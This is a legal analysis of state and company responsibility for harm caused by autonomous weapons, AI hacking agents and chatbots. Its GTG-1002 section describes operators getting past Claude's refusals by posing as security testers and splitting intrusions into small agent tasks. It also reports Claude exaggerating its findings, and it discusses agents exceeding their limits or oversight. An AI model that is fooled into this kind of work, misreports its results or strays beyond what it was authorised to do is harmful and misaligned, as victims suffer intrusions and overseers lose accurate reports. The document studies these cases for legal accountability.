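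Under Article 7, Libya would still be responsible if the government had banned autonomous attacks near the road and an officer launched one anyway, since the officer was fighting its war with its equipment. In wars between states the rule may go further. Article 91 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions makes a party to the conflict responsible for "all acts" of members of its armed forces, and some scholars read this as covering even what soldiers do as private individuals, because it is often impossible to tell whether soldiers at war were acting officially. The fighting between Tripoli and Haftar was not a war between states, so a claimant there would rely on Article 7.

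The disobedience that Article 7 covers is the officer's. Software cannot act against its instructions, as Samuli Haataja observes in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (Liivoja and Väljataga, 2021), although it can do things that nobody foresaw or intended. A drone that hits the wrong lorry has therefore not exceeded its authority in the sense of that article, and Libya's responsibility does not depend on treating it as if it had.

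If Turkish soldiers launched the drone, the strike would be Turkey's act under Article 4, unless Turkey had put the soldiers at Libya's disposal and under Libya's exclusive direction, in which case it would be Libya's act under Article 6. Supplying the drone would not by itself make the strike Turkey's, just as the CIA's reported sale of the aircraft to a contra group did not make the raid on Managua's airport an act of the United States. But the transfer was Turkey's act, and the panel found that it violated the arms embargo. That finding did not depend on how the drone chose its targets or whether it attacked anything.

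A supplier state may also be responsible for helping another state commit a wrongful act. *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?* (Zigane, 2026) lists three conditions under Article 16. The supplier must know the circumstances that make the other state's act wrongful. It must give the aid in order to facilitate that act, and the aid must actually do so. The act must also be one that would be wrongful if the supplier committed it. Zigane thinks that American aid to Israel, whose army has used AI to select targets in Gaza, seems to meet these conditions. Purpose is the hardest to prove, because a supplier usually wants its ally to win and may be indifferent to how it conducts particular strikes. Even if a claimant proves purpose, the supplier is responsible only for its help, and the other state remains responsible for the strike.

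### If an allied militia used it

Armed groups from the capital, Misrata and other towns did much of the fighting for Tripoli. The government had given some of them official status, and their members would count as state organs or as people empowered by law to exercise public authority. For a group without that status, the claimant would have to rely on Article 8 and prove that the state gave instructions or had effective control of the operation.

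Zigane argues that effective control is extremely difficult to prove when a militia uses AI weapons, because humans control less of the attack and the algorithms are opaque. Zigane therefore prefers the Yugoslavia tribunal's test of overall control, which is easier to meet. The difficulty seems overstated. An opaque algorithm may hide why a drone picked one lorry over another, but effective control concerns the dealings between the state and the militia. Someone had to choose the road, the hour and the type of target before the launch, and the evidence about those choices is ordinary. If it shows that a government officer made them, the drone's autonomy has not weakened the case. The International Court of Justice has also rejected overall control as a test for state responsibility, so Zigane is arguing for a change in the law.

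Haataja reaches a similar result for cyber operations. If a state has effective control of a private group when the group programs and launches an autonomous tool, the harm is the state's act even if nobody supervises the tool afterwards. Citing the *Tallinn Manual*, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, Haataja adds that supplying the malware alone does not give the state such control. By the same reasoning, a government that gave drones to a militia and left it to fight on its own would not have effective control of the strikes.

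### Is there a human act to attribute?

When a state's own soldiers use an autonomous weapon, the general rules seem to attribute the weapon's actions to the state without difficulty. Most scholars agree, though for different reasons. A few think the actions of a sufficiently independent machine would not be attributable to the state.

In *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, Boutin notes that the Articles attribute only what human beings do or fail to do. She infers that some human conduct must also have helped to cause the breach. Because the operator of a fast or opaque system may have almost no influence on what it does, she looks for the people who did have influence, often further up the chain of command.

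In the simplest situation Boutin considers, a soldier uses image recognition as an aid but can also see the target, so the attack is plainly the soldier's act. In the second, an air-defence system fires automatically at incoming threats. Its operator may have a moment to abort, with little idea of what is happening outside, so Boutin looks instead to the people who decided to deploy the system and set the limits within which it could fire. In the third, software recommends targets and a soldier approves them. The relevant conduct is the soldier's approval if the soldier can exercise real judgement, or the decision to adopt the software if it works too fast for that. The state is responsible in each situation because all these people are state organs. On STM's account, the Kargu-2 belongs with the systems that a soldier directs or approves, and on the panel's account it belongs with the air-defence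 system. Libya would be responsible for a strike by its soldiers on either account.

The fourth situation involves a future AI so independent that its link to any human conduct might be "too vague and weak" for attribution. Boutin suggests that lawyers could then treat the AI itself, under Article 8, as acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. She dislikes the idea because it implies that a machine can be an actor in its own right, and she would prefer people to keep control.

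Gaeta thinks the problem does not exist. She mainly disputes Boutin's assumption that human conduct must cause the breach before it can be attributed. Roberto Ago, who drafted the original attribution rules for the International Law Commission, described attribution as a legal operation unrelated to natural causality, and the Commission's 2001 commentary takes the same position. Attribution depends on whether a person was performing a function of the state. A soldier who launches an attack is doing so, and the attack remains the state's act even if the weapon then goes wrong.

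She also finds Boutin's scheme inconsistent. If the decision to deploy an automatic air-defence system is enough of a cause, the decision to deploy a more independent weapon should be enough too. And if causation stretches that far, it excludes nothing and might as well be dropped. Gaeta also warns that a rule excusing unexplained software errors would give armies, which already keep most details of their operations secret, another way to avoid scrutiny.

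Gaeta has the better reading of the Articles. Boutin argues that because only humans act for states, human conduct must cause the breach. The commentary supports the premise but not the conclusion. As Gaeta accepts, a particular obligation may still require proof that the conduct caused damage, but that is part of proving the breach. Gaeta's argument is strongest for attacks, because the laws of war bind the warring parties directly, whatever weapon they use. Some other rules are worded differently. For example, the treaties on rescue at sea oblige states to make a ship's master help people in distress, and lawyers debate whether they apply to a ship with no master on board.

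Rohit Gupta's *Who Let the Bots Out* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) also rejects Boutin's reliance on causation. Gupta goes too far in claiming that Boutin absolves the state when a fully autonomous system exceeds its mandate, because she offers Article 8 as a way to hold the state responsible. Gupta also argues that Articles 4, 5, 7 and 8 cover only the humans who deploy or control a system, so Article 7 does not cover a machine that exceeds its mandate. Gupta would rely instead on the state's duty to prevent harm to people in its territory and to other states.

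That duty is a useful fallback, but it supports a weaker claim. Gupta admits that a state could plead that it had done its best or could not have foreseen what the software would do, and that the duty to prevent cross-border harm has mostly concerned physical damage. It is also unclear why a fallback is needed when soldiers use weapons. If launching the attack is the relevant act, it does not matter that Article 7 does not address the machine.

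A small minority denies attribution outright. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, cites J-G Castel and Matthew Castel for the view that a state is not responsible for fully autonomous machines unless it has direct and effective control over what they do. Gupta reports Jaemin Lee's related argument that it may become unfair to hold a creator or owner responsible for a system that has outgrown human control. The weakness of this position is that it applies a test meant for private people to the army's own equipment. Under Article 7, a state is responsible even for a soldier who ignores every order and so is outside its control, and it would be strange if an army could avoid that responsibility by replacing the soldier with a drone.

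### Software as an organ or a "person"

Pacholska agrees that existing law covers autonomous weapons through the commander who decides to use them. She distinguishes today's weapons, which choose targets from a class that humans have defined, from fully autonomous weapons, which could change their own rules of operation. In 2022 she wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. She proposes that the law treat them as agents of the state and attribute their conduct to the state much as it does the conduct of state organs.

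The idea builds on a 1949 opinion of the International Court of Justice, which described an agent of the United Nations as "any person through whom it acts". Pacholska sees no reason to limit that to humans, and would read Article 4 as covering "organs or agents". This would not give the machine rights or moral standing. She presents it as a proposal for future law, which no court has adopted. International law currently has no general rule on a state's responsibility for its objects, only special regimes such as the one for space objects, under which the launching state pays for damage on the ground without proof of fault.

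Pacholska's main reason is fairness to the commander. She argues that if the state's responsibility depends on the commander's wrongful conduct, an officer could be punished for a malfunction even after using a tested and approved weapon in the conditions it was tested for. This does not follow, because a state can be responsible without anyone convicting or disciplining the individual who acted for it, and Pacholska herself notes that the individual's state of mind is in principle irrelevant. Her proposal would be more convincing if there were a realistic situation in which no official had done anything that a court could attribute to the state.

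Haataja considers what would happen if a state gave software its own legal personality, perhaps to distance itself from what the software did. Article 4 refers to any "person or entity" that has the status of an organ under the state's internal law, and the Commission meant "organ" very broadly. A program with official status could fit that wording. If the state withheld the status, the program could still be an organ in fact under the complete dependence test. Boutin and Gupta reply that the drafters used "entity" for bodies made up of people. They are probably right about what the drafters meant, but the text is open enough for a court to treat a program as an organ if a state tried to use it to avoid responsibility.

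The words "person or group of persons" in Article 8 are harder to extend to software. The drafting history shows that "person" includes companies, and Haataja notes that the commentary sometimes uses the phrase "persons or entities", but companies have people in them. More importantly, a claimant would not want software to be a person under Article 8. The claimant would then have to prove that the state had instructed, directed or controlled the machine in carrying out the unlawful act, which is difficult when the machine is unpredictable. If the software is a tool, the claimant only has to prove that soldiers were using it.

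So software need not be a "person" under either article. Haataja treats autonomous software as a tool, even when its makers cannot predict what it will do. One example is Mayhem, a program built to defend its own server while attacking others. Its decisions about which weaknesses to repair often surprised its developers, but they had set its goal and given it its techniques. Haataja therefore describes the "control link" between humans and software as modified rather than severed. The law does not require even this much control to attribute the acts of a state's own organs to the state.

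### Attribution without a breach

Autonomy causes a claimant more trouble in proving breach than in proving attribution. *Autonomous cyber capabilities and international law*, a paper from the Australian Army's research centre, finds that autonomy raises few new legal issues in cyber operations but increases the risk of violations, because AI tools are more likely to have unintended effects. Whether an unintended effect is a violation depends on the rule.

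The central rule is the principle of distinction, which allows armies to attack fighters and military objects but not civilians. Pacholska tests it with an invented case. A base near the front has a gun system that identifies approaching threats. One night, villagers fleeing an attack run towards the base, carrying machetes for protection, and do not respond to lights and warnings. The system marks them as a threat. The commander asks the sentries to check, they confirm it, and the commander gives the order to fire.

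In Pacholska's view, the killings are the state's act but do not violate the principle of distinction if the commander took every feasible precaution. She relies on a 2005 award by the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which found that Eritrean shelling had caused considerable damage to civilian property but found no proof that Eritrea had aimed at civilians or otherwise acted unlawfully. She also cites a 2017 English judgment on arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the official positions of Israel, New Zealand and the United States. Gaeta disagrees, arguing that even an honest and reasonable mistake does not excuse an attack on civilians. Supporters of her view point out that the treaties mention intent when they define the war crime of attacking civilians, but not when they set out the basic rule.

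The law is unsettled, and Pacholska calls the support for her own position modest. But the disagreement matters less when an army has been careless, because carelessness breaches the separate duty to take precautions. In the second version of her example, the gun system fires at the villagers without human approval. She considers this a breach, because the commander could have had the target checked and did not. A commander who removes the human check therefore loses the best argument that the attack was an honest mistake.

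A state might instead blame a malfunction. Pacholska writes that lawyers usually treat a simple mechanical failure as *force majeure*, an excuse under Article 23 for events beyond a state's control that make it materially impossible to comply. A design flaw, however, may mean that the state failed to review the weapon properly. Gaeta doubts that an army could often meet the conditions of Article 23 for an autonomous weapon. Her doubt seems justified, because a state cannot use this excuse if it accepted the risk of the event, as it arguably does by fielding a weapon it knows to be unpredictable.

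The strikes that the UN panel described in Libya may well have been attributable and lawful. Retreating soldiers remain legitimate targets unless they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. The lorry driver would be a harder case. If the drone had no data link, the operator could not have checked the lorry just before the attack, so a court would look at what the operator knew at launch, especially about civilian traffic on the road. Gaeta cites the argument that even a weapon unable to tell soldiers from civilians can be lawful where civilians are known to be absent, but that would not cover a coast road on which civilians were travelling.

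Boutin identifies a breach that can occur before a weapon is used. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires a state to determine, before adopting a new weapon, whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. A state that skips this review is responsible even if the weapon never harms anyone, and honest mistakes on the battlefield do not change that. Turkey, unlike Libya, is not a party to the Protocol, but Boutin derives a similar duty from the Geneva Conventions, which bind both states and require them to "ensure respect" for the laws of war. She argues that this duty covers weapons bought from others, so a government is not excused because it failed to ask the manufacturer how the system works.

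### The UN talks at the end of 2026

Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular types of weapon. In 2022, Pacholska reports, the treaty's expert group affirmed that a state is responsible for every internationally wrongful act it commits, including acts involving autonomous weapons, and that the humans who plan and conduct attacks must obey the laws of war. According to Gupta, a 2024 summit on military AI added that responsibility can never be transferred to machines. These statements rule out blaming the weapon, but they leave open whether an honest mistake is a breach.

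The treaty's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to begin negotiating binding rules. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that early in the week a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a protocol by 2028. But the conference works by consensus, and Russia and the United States weakened the text as the week went on. At about two in the morning on Saturday, 21 November, the draft still provided for negotiating an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". By half past three both had been removed, and states had agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

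The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to write the text. States will then decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the result and repeated its call for rules that preserve meaningful human control.

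Russia has a point about attribution, since existing rules already make a state answer for its soldiers' weapons. Binding rules would mainly change what counts as a breach. If a treaty required human control over each attack, a government would violate it by sending out a Kargu-2 in the mode the UN panel described, even if the drone hit the right lorry. A claimant would still have to prove which mode the operator had used.

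## A Chinese state-linked group and Claude Code: control over operators who use AI agents

Soldiers who launch a drone are organs of their state, so the strike counts as the state's act. The status of hackers is harder to prove, and governments rarely admit to employing them. When hackers use AI agents, a claimant has to connect the state to the hackers and then the hackers to what the agents did. In the best-documented case so far, a campaign that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, it is fairly easy to connect the hackers to the agents' actions but harder to connect the state to the hackers.

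### The campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group was using Claude Code, its AI agent for programming, to break into organisations' networks. Over the next ten days Anthropic closed the group's accounts and notified organisations that the group had attacked. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic named GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

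The operators wrote a control program that split each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to several copies of the agent at once. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful work, so the operators claimed to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. The agents mapped networks, found weaknesses, collected passwords and sorted stolen data by its likely intelligence value, mostly with freely available security tools.

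Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, making several requests a second at its peak. People chose the targets, approved the move from surveying a network to breaking into it, authorised the use of stolen passwords to go further, and decided what data to take. In one example, an agent spent one to four hours finding and testing a way in, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. The operators had to check the agents' work because Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or reported passwords that did not work.

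Outside researchers were "much more measured" than Anthropic about the campaign's significance, according to Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025). Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, objected that outsiders could not tell how often people had needed to step in. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that people had built the control program and that this was the hardest part. He thought the campaign would have taken a team of about ten without AI. The exact percentage of autonomous work has little legal importance, because attribution depends on who made the decisions, and Anthropic and its critics agree that people made the main ones.

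### The evidence against China

Anthropic stated "with high confidence" that the group was state-sponsored, but its report contained no evidence for this. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a reprinted New York Times article, reported that Anthropic had not disclosed how it identified the hackers. The report also lacked "indicators of compromise", the technical traces that let other defenders look for the same intruder. Several security specialists criticized this omission, including the British researcher Kevin Beaumont and a consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms and research labs.

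Klein also gave reasons for blaming China. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and its targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. Its members mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. He said there was other evidence he could not reveal.

China's government rejected the accusation the day after Anthropic published it. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' transcript of a press conference on 14 November, spokesman Lin Jian said he was not familiar with the specifics, called such accusations groundless, and said China opposes hacking and acts against it under its laws.

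Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose developer could watch them. She suggested that they may have wanted publicity, as a message to Washington, though any guess about their motive is speculation. MITRE, which maintains a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques, used the more cautious phrase "likely China nexus espionage actor". By September 2026, Anthropic itself was calling the campaign "suspected state-sponsored" in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

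The overlap with earlier hackers is probably the strongest of Klein's reasons, but outsiders cannot check it. The working hours fit a salaried job in China, though the employer could be a ministry, a contractor or an ordinary company, and a careful impostor could imitate the hours. The choice of targets shows that the hackers wanted the same information as the ministry, but criminals may steal information they expect a government to buy.

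After later investigations, Anthropic now considers that the sophistication of an attack no longer reliably indicates who is behind it, because AI gives small groups abilities that once required a large organisation. One group, which it calls GTG-10007, targeted about fifty organisations and ran a system that gathered material matching the priorities of state intelligence. But two of its members were undergraduates in Hunan province, one of whom had interned at a Chinese security company and was applying for an offensive hacking job at another.

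International law sets no single standard of proof for such accusations. According to Chen and colleagues, the prevailing view is that governments need stronger evidence for more severe responses. A UN expert group advised in 2015 that states should substantiate their accusations, and that traffic from a country's territory or networks may not be enough to blame its government. Anthropic could close accounts without meeting a court's standard of proof, but a government that wanted to take countermeasures against China would need much more evidence than Klein has made public.

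### From the state to the operators

"State-sponsored" is a term from the security industry, not from the law of state responsibility. It could describe intelligence officers, contractors working on government orders, or thieves who regularly sell to a government, and the law treats the three differently.

If the operators were officers of the Ministry of State Security, their intrusions were China's acts under Article 4, unless they hacked in a personal capacity for private gain. Activity during regular office hours would count slightly against that explanation, since people usually do private work after their day job.

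A contractor's conduct can be the state's under Article 5 if the state's law empowers the contractor to exercise governmental authority, the conduct involves that authority, and the contractor is acting in that capacity. Chen and colleagues accept that a contract can be enough to confer the authority, and give the example of a security company that a government hires to neutralise foreign cyber threats. The International Law Commission's commentary is stricter and requires the state's law to authorise the conduct specifically as an exercise of public authority. A secret agreement to buy stolen data might not satisfy that. If a claimant can prove that Article 5 applies, Article 7 applies too, so the contractor's acts remain the state's even if it disobeys.

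Article 8 covers contractors without such powers, but only if the state instructed, directed or controlled them in carrying out the intrusion. The state's use of the results does not prove that. Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun* describes Chinese state-affiliated groups that work much like businesses, attacking many organisations and then selling what they steal to government and commercial customers. It describes GTG-1002 as a perfect fit for this pattern. If that is right, the group may have chosen its own targets and found a buyer afterwards, in which case Article 8 would not make the intrusions China's acts. The purchase would not amount to adoption under Article 11 either, because that requires a clear acceptance of responsibility at the highest level of government. China could therefore not be legally responsible for the intrusions even if Anthropic is right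 that the group was state-sponsored.

The agents' autonomy makes little difference to whether the operators' actions count as the state's. Articles 4, 5 and 8 concern the relationship between a government and people, and the evidence for it is the same employment records, contracts, messages and payments whether those people type every command or approve a summary. AI may make that evidence harder to find, because one operator doing the work of ten needs a smaller budget and fewer colleagues, so there are fewer payments to trace and fewer people who might talk.

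Even if a claimant proved that the operators worked for China, it would still have to show that China had breached international law. International law has no general prohibition on spying in peacetime, and states disagree about when a remote intrusion violates another state's sovereignty. A breach would be harder to establish for a campaign that copied files than for one that shut down a power supply.

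### From the operators to the agent

The evidence about what the operators did with Claude is much better. They gave their instructions through accounts that Anthropic could inspect, and the agents kept detailed records of each attack so that another operator could take over. On the general view that autonomous software is a tool, nobody has to prove that the operators controlled each step. Even if a machine wrote every line of code, the intrusion was theirs because they picked the organisation, started the agents and approved the break-in.

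However, account records do not always identify the operator. Anthropic found that criminals steal customers' access keys partly so that their activity appears to be the customer's. One French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations using only stolen keys.

Autonomy matters when the agent does something that no operator chose or approved. In *Two nodes of interaction* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Tsvetelina van Benthem imagines a state whose defensive AI mounts an operation against another country without the knowledge of the people who deployed it. If those people are officials, their decision to deploy the system should be enough to attribute the operation to the state, as it is with an army's drones. It is harder to determine whether the state has committed a breach if the obligation requires intention or knowledge.

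Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, argues that intention should matter less as these systems spread. He holds a state that deploys an AI cyber tool responsible for the reasonably foreseeable consequences, including those that follow from poor testing or supervision. In his view, only a highly sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation of the tool by someone else might break the causal chain. Foreseeability is a sensible standard for judging how careful a state was, but it cannot replace a link between the state and the people who operate the agent. If private hackers launch an agent for their own purposes, the state where they live does not become responsible merely because it could have predicted the attack.

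### One operation, four sets of facts

The earlier example, in which an AI agent shut down a substation, can show how the three tests apply. Suppose the neighbouring state's intelligence ministry had dealings with the security firm, and the firm's staff launched the agent. The firm has no public powers, so Article 5 does not apply and the claimant must rely on Article 8.

If the ministry orders the firm in writing to shut down that particular substation and the firm accepts, the order meets the instruction test, even if the ministry did not know how the firm would do it or that it would use an AI agent. The claimant does not also need to prove effective control. The order alone would not prove it, because the ministry may have had no part in running the attack and no way to stop it.

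In a version of the case without an order, the ministry pays the firm, gives it hacking tools and access to a powerful model, and agrees with its director that energy companies should be the priority. The firm picks the substation and the night. These facts resemble the American support for the contras, which did not make the contras' abuses American acts. Choosing a sector is far from ordering an attack, though the claimant might argue that the agreed priority was a deliberately vague instruction. The overall control test fits better, since the ministry both supports the firm and helps with its general planning. But the Yugoslavia tribunal developed that test for groups organised like an army. A militia's cyber unit might qualify, but an ordinary company probably would not, even though it has managers and rules. The International Court of Justice would reject the test in either case. The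 ministry could still be responsible for its own help to the firm, as the United States was for arming the contras.

A small change to these facts could establish effective control. GTG-1002's agents waited for a person's approval before breaking in. If the firm's agent sent its requests for approval to a ministry officer who could start, pause or call off the attack, the ministry would be controlling the specific operation, even though the firm did all the work. The system might also record each approval, which could make effective control easier to prove than it was with guerrillas.

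If the ministry only gave the firm money, none of the three tests is met. Chen and colleagues add that sheltering hackers or tolerating what they do is not enough either.

In a final variation on the written-order case, the agent follows a maintenance company's connection out of the substation and shuts down a hospital in a third country, which nobody at the ministry or the firm had considered. Chen and colleagues write that conduct beyond the state's instructions is not attributable under the instruction test, and the neighbouring government would certainly argue that it had ordered an attack on only one substation. But that rule is about a contractor who decides to do something else, whereas here the firm did what the ministry asked and its software went further.

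Launching the agent was probably the state's act, and the damage to the hospital was a consequence of it. Whether the state breached an obligation to the third country would then depend on the rule in question and perhaps on how foreseeable the spread was. If the ministry had required the firm to confine the agent to the substation's network and the firm had removed that limit, the firm would have departed from its instructions, and the state would not normally be responsible for that departure. No international court has decided such a case.

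| Facts | Instruction | Effective control | Overall control | Is the attack the state's act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written order naming the substation | Met | Not proved by the order alone | Not proved by a single order | Yes |
| Money, tools and general planning | Not met, unless the plan amounts to a vague order | Not met, unless the ministry also runs or approves the attack | Possibly met for a militia's cyber unit; probably not for a company | No, on the International Court of Justice's approach |
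| Money alone | Not met | Not met | Not met | No |
| Written order, but the agent strays to a hospital | Probably met if the firm launched the agent as ordered | Met only if the ministry was also running the operation | Not proved by a single order | Probably, unless the firm removed limits that the ministry had set |

### The model's developer

Anthropic's model did most of the tactical work, but the law of state responsibility does not make Anthropic complicit in the operation, because that law binds states and Anthropic is a private company. Article 16, on helping another state to commit a wrongful act, would matter only if the supplier were a state or its acts were attributable to one, as when a government laboratory knowingly gives an allied spy agency a model to break into a hospital. Anthropic also did not intend to help GTG-1002, whose operators lied to get Claude to do the work.

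The power to stop an operation is different from running it. Anthropic could shut off every account, which arguably gave it more direct control over the agents than any government had. But it did not choose the targets, and when it found the campaign, it used that power to end it. The United States could likewise have cut off the money that kept the contras supplied, and the International Court of Justice treated that power as only potential control.

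A victim could still sue a developer for negligence in a national court, arguing that it should have detected the misuse sooner. Just Security points out that Anthropic could see and stop the campaign only because the group used a model running on the company's own systems. A developer that releases a model for anyone to download usually cannot see how people use it or cut them off, so a claim against it would have to concern the decision to release the model or the safeguards built in beforehand.

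### When a government hires companies to hack

The United States is building a system in which private companies will openly hack foreign targets under contract. In the White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (12 August 2026), President Trump ordered the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security to let vetted American companies spy on and disrupt foreign criminal groups online. Two programme directors must review every operation and give the company "written approval and direction" before it acts. If a company finds that an operation has exceeded its limits, it must stop and notify the government. The directors may not approve operations likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to amount to a use of force under international law.

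Much of the wording about control has a domestic purpose. Cooper and Chertoff (2026), in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, explain that American law makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, but exempts lawfully authorised activity by law enforcement and intelligence agencies. To benefit from the exemption, the companies need to act on the government's behalf, though no court has squarely decided whether it covers private contractors.

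The same wording would help a foreign government trying to hold the United States responsible. Written approval of a specific operation is close to the first set of facts in the table, and the required supervision is evidence of effective control. A state that wanted to deny its role in hacking would avoid this kind of paperwork. Article 5 may apply too, because the companies would be taking part in law enforcement under government authority.

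The memorandum does not mention AI agents, but Cooper and Chertoff expect that some companies may use them. They warn that an agent which bypasses its limits or human oversight would be operating outside government supervision and could expose the company to significant liability. A recent Supreme Court decision about the contractor Fluor prevents contractors from claiming the government's immunity for conduct that the government did not order or authorise. Under international law, however, if Article 5 applies, Article 7 makes the United States responsible even when the company exceeds its authority. An agent that exceeded its orders by entering a foreign hospital's network could therefore leave the company liable for damages in an American court and the United States responsible to the foreign state.

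The memorandum also tells officials to assume that a foreign criminal group is independent of any government unless clear intelligence establishes otherwise, so an American company might attack a group that secretly works for a state. The programme has barely started. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*, reported in October that the administration had not yet settled how to pay the companies or what protection to give them.

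### Due diligence when attribution fails

If a claimant cannot prove that the operators acted for the state, it can argue instead that the state had a duty of due diligence and should have stopped them.

The leading case is still the International Court of Justice's 1949 judgment in Corfu Channel. Two British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946, and more than forty sailors died. Britain suggested that Yugoslavia had laid the mines with Albania's help, but the Court found no adequate proof of who had laid them. It inferred that Albania knew about the minelaying, because Albania watched the strait closely and its lookouts could not have missed it. The Court held that every state has an obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights.

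The Court also refused to presume that a state knows about everything that happens on its territory, but it allowed a victim who cannot enter that territory to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. Some writers on cyber operations want the state where an attack originated to have to prove its innocence, but Chen and colleagues found that existing law does not require this. Albania's lookouts could see the strait, but no government watches every server in its territory, so a claimant in a cyber case would usually need to show that somebody had told the government about the operation or that officials were already monitoring the group.

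In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice gave due diligence a much larger role. It held that customary law requires states to use all the means at their disposal to prevent significant harm to the environment. How much a state must do depends partly on its resources and the available science. A state can be responsible for failing to regulate private companies' emissions, but only that failure counts as its act, not the emissions. If the same reasoning applied to hacking, a state's responsibility would depend on whether it had adequate laws and investigators, not only on whether it ignored a warning about one attack. But the opinion is about the environment, and extending it to computer networks would be a significant step.

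Governments disagree about whether due diligence is binding in cyberspace. The Netherlands, France, Germany and Japan have said that it is. The United Kingdom, the United States, Israel and New Zealand have doubted that a general or cyber-specific duty exists in customary law. Both sides can cite the UN expert group's 2015 report, which said that states "should not knowingly allow" others to use their territory for wrongful cyber acts, because this wording closely follows Corfu Channel but appears in a list of voluntary norms. Chen and colleagues are divided in the same way. The European members of the group maintain that a state must at least stop a continuing wrongful operation that starts in or passes through its networks. The Chinese members read the 2015 report as requiring the accusing state to produce the evidence.

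The doubters reasonably point to the lack of settled practice in this field, but Corfu Channel did not limit its rule to mines or the sea. A state that rejects the rule for computers should have to explain why they are an exception. The narrow European version is also not very demanding, since it would oblige a government only to act on an operation it knows about, not to monitor the internet.

That narrow duty would do little to stop an agent that can break into a network in an afternoon. Anthropic needed ten days to map GTG-1002's campaign even with access to the accounts. By the time a victim had identified the source, persuaded its own government and sent Beijing a request, the intrusion would probably be over. The duty would matter more for a group that kept attacking for months after China had received evidence. To get compensation, the claimant would also have to link its loss to the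 government's inaction. Albania had to pay about £844,000 because a warning could have saved the ships, but Bosnia received no compensation over Srebrenica because it could not prove such a link.

An operation that relies on a hosted model may also pass through a country with no connection to the hackers. If Claude was running in an American data centre, the European members' version of the duty would apply to the United States as well as China. Once American officials knew of the campaign, they would have had to take reasonable steps to stop it, such as making sure that Anthropic closed the accounts, which it did without waiting for an order.

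## Air Canada, a Hangzhou chatbot and Workday: when a system's words or decisions are the company's

Companies rarely hide that an AI system is theirs. An airline puts a chatbot on its own website, and an employer sends applicants to a screening page under its own name, so nobody has to trace who is behind the system, as they do in hacking cases, where tracing is hard. The disputes are about the legal effect of what the system says or decides. A company may have to honour a chatbot's statement that none of its staff wrote. When one firm builds the software and another does the hiring, either or both may be liable for a rejection. Air Canada lost a case about its chatbot in 2024, a Chinese AI company won one in 2025, and the software company Workday is still fighting a case about job screening in California.

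### The refund advice on Air Canada's website

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". This was wrong, and the words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page explaining that the airline did not accept applications after travel.

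Moffatt bought full-price tickets there and back and applied for the reduction within a week. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused the refund. Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers, who decided the case for the tribunal, took this to mean that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, though the airline had not used that phrase, and called it "a remarkable submission". The argument would have failed even if the chatbot had been a person, because companies are normally vicariously liable for careless advice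 from their staff. Some laws, including one in California, now bar companies from blaming the autonomy of their AI.

Rivers treated the chatbot as part of Air Canada's website and held the airline responsible for everything on the site, whether it appeared on a fixed page or in a chat window. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care and carelessly made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Rivers found all of this proved. The airline could not explain why a customer should have trusted the linked page more than the chatbot, or checked one part of the site against another. Moffatt would not have flown at such short notice for the full fare. Rivers did not need to find that the chatbot had changed the terms of the ticket, or that anyone at Air Canada had meant to offer late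 refunds.

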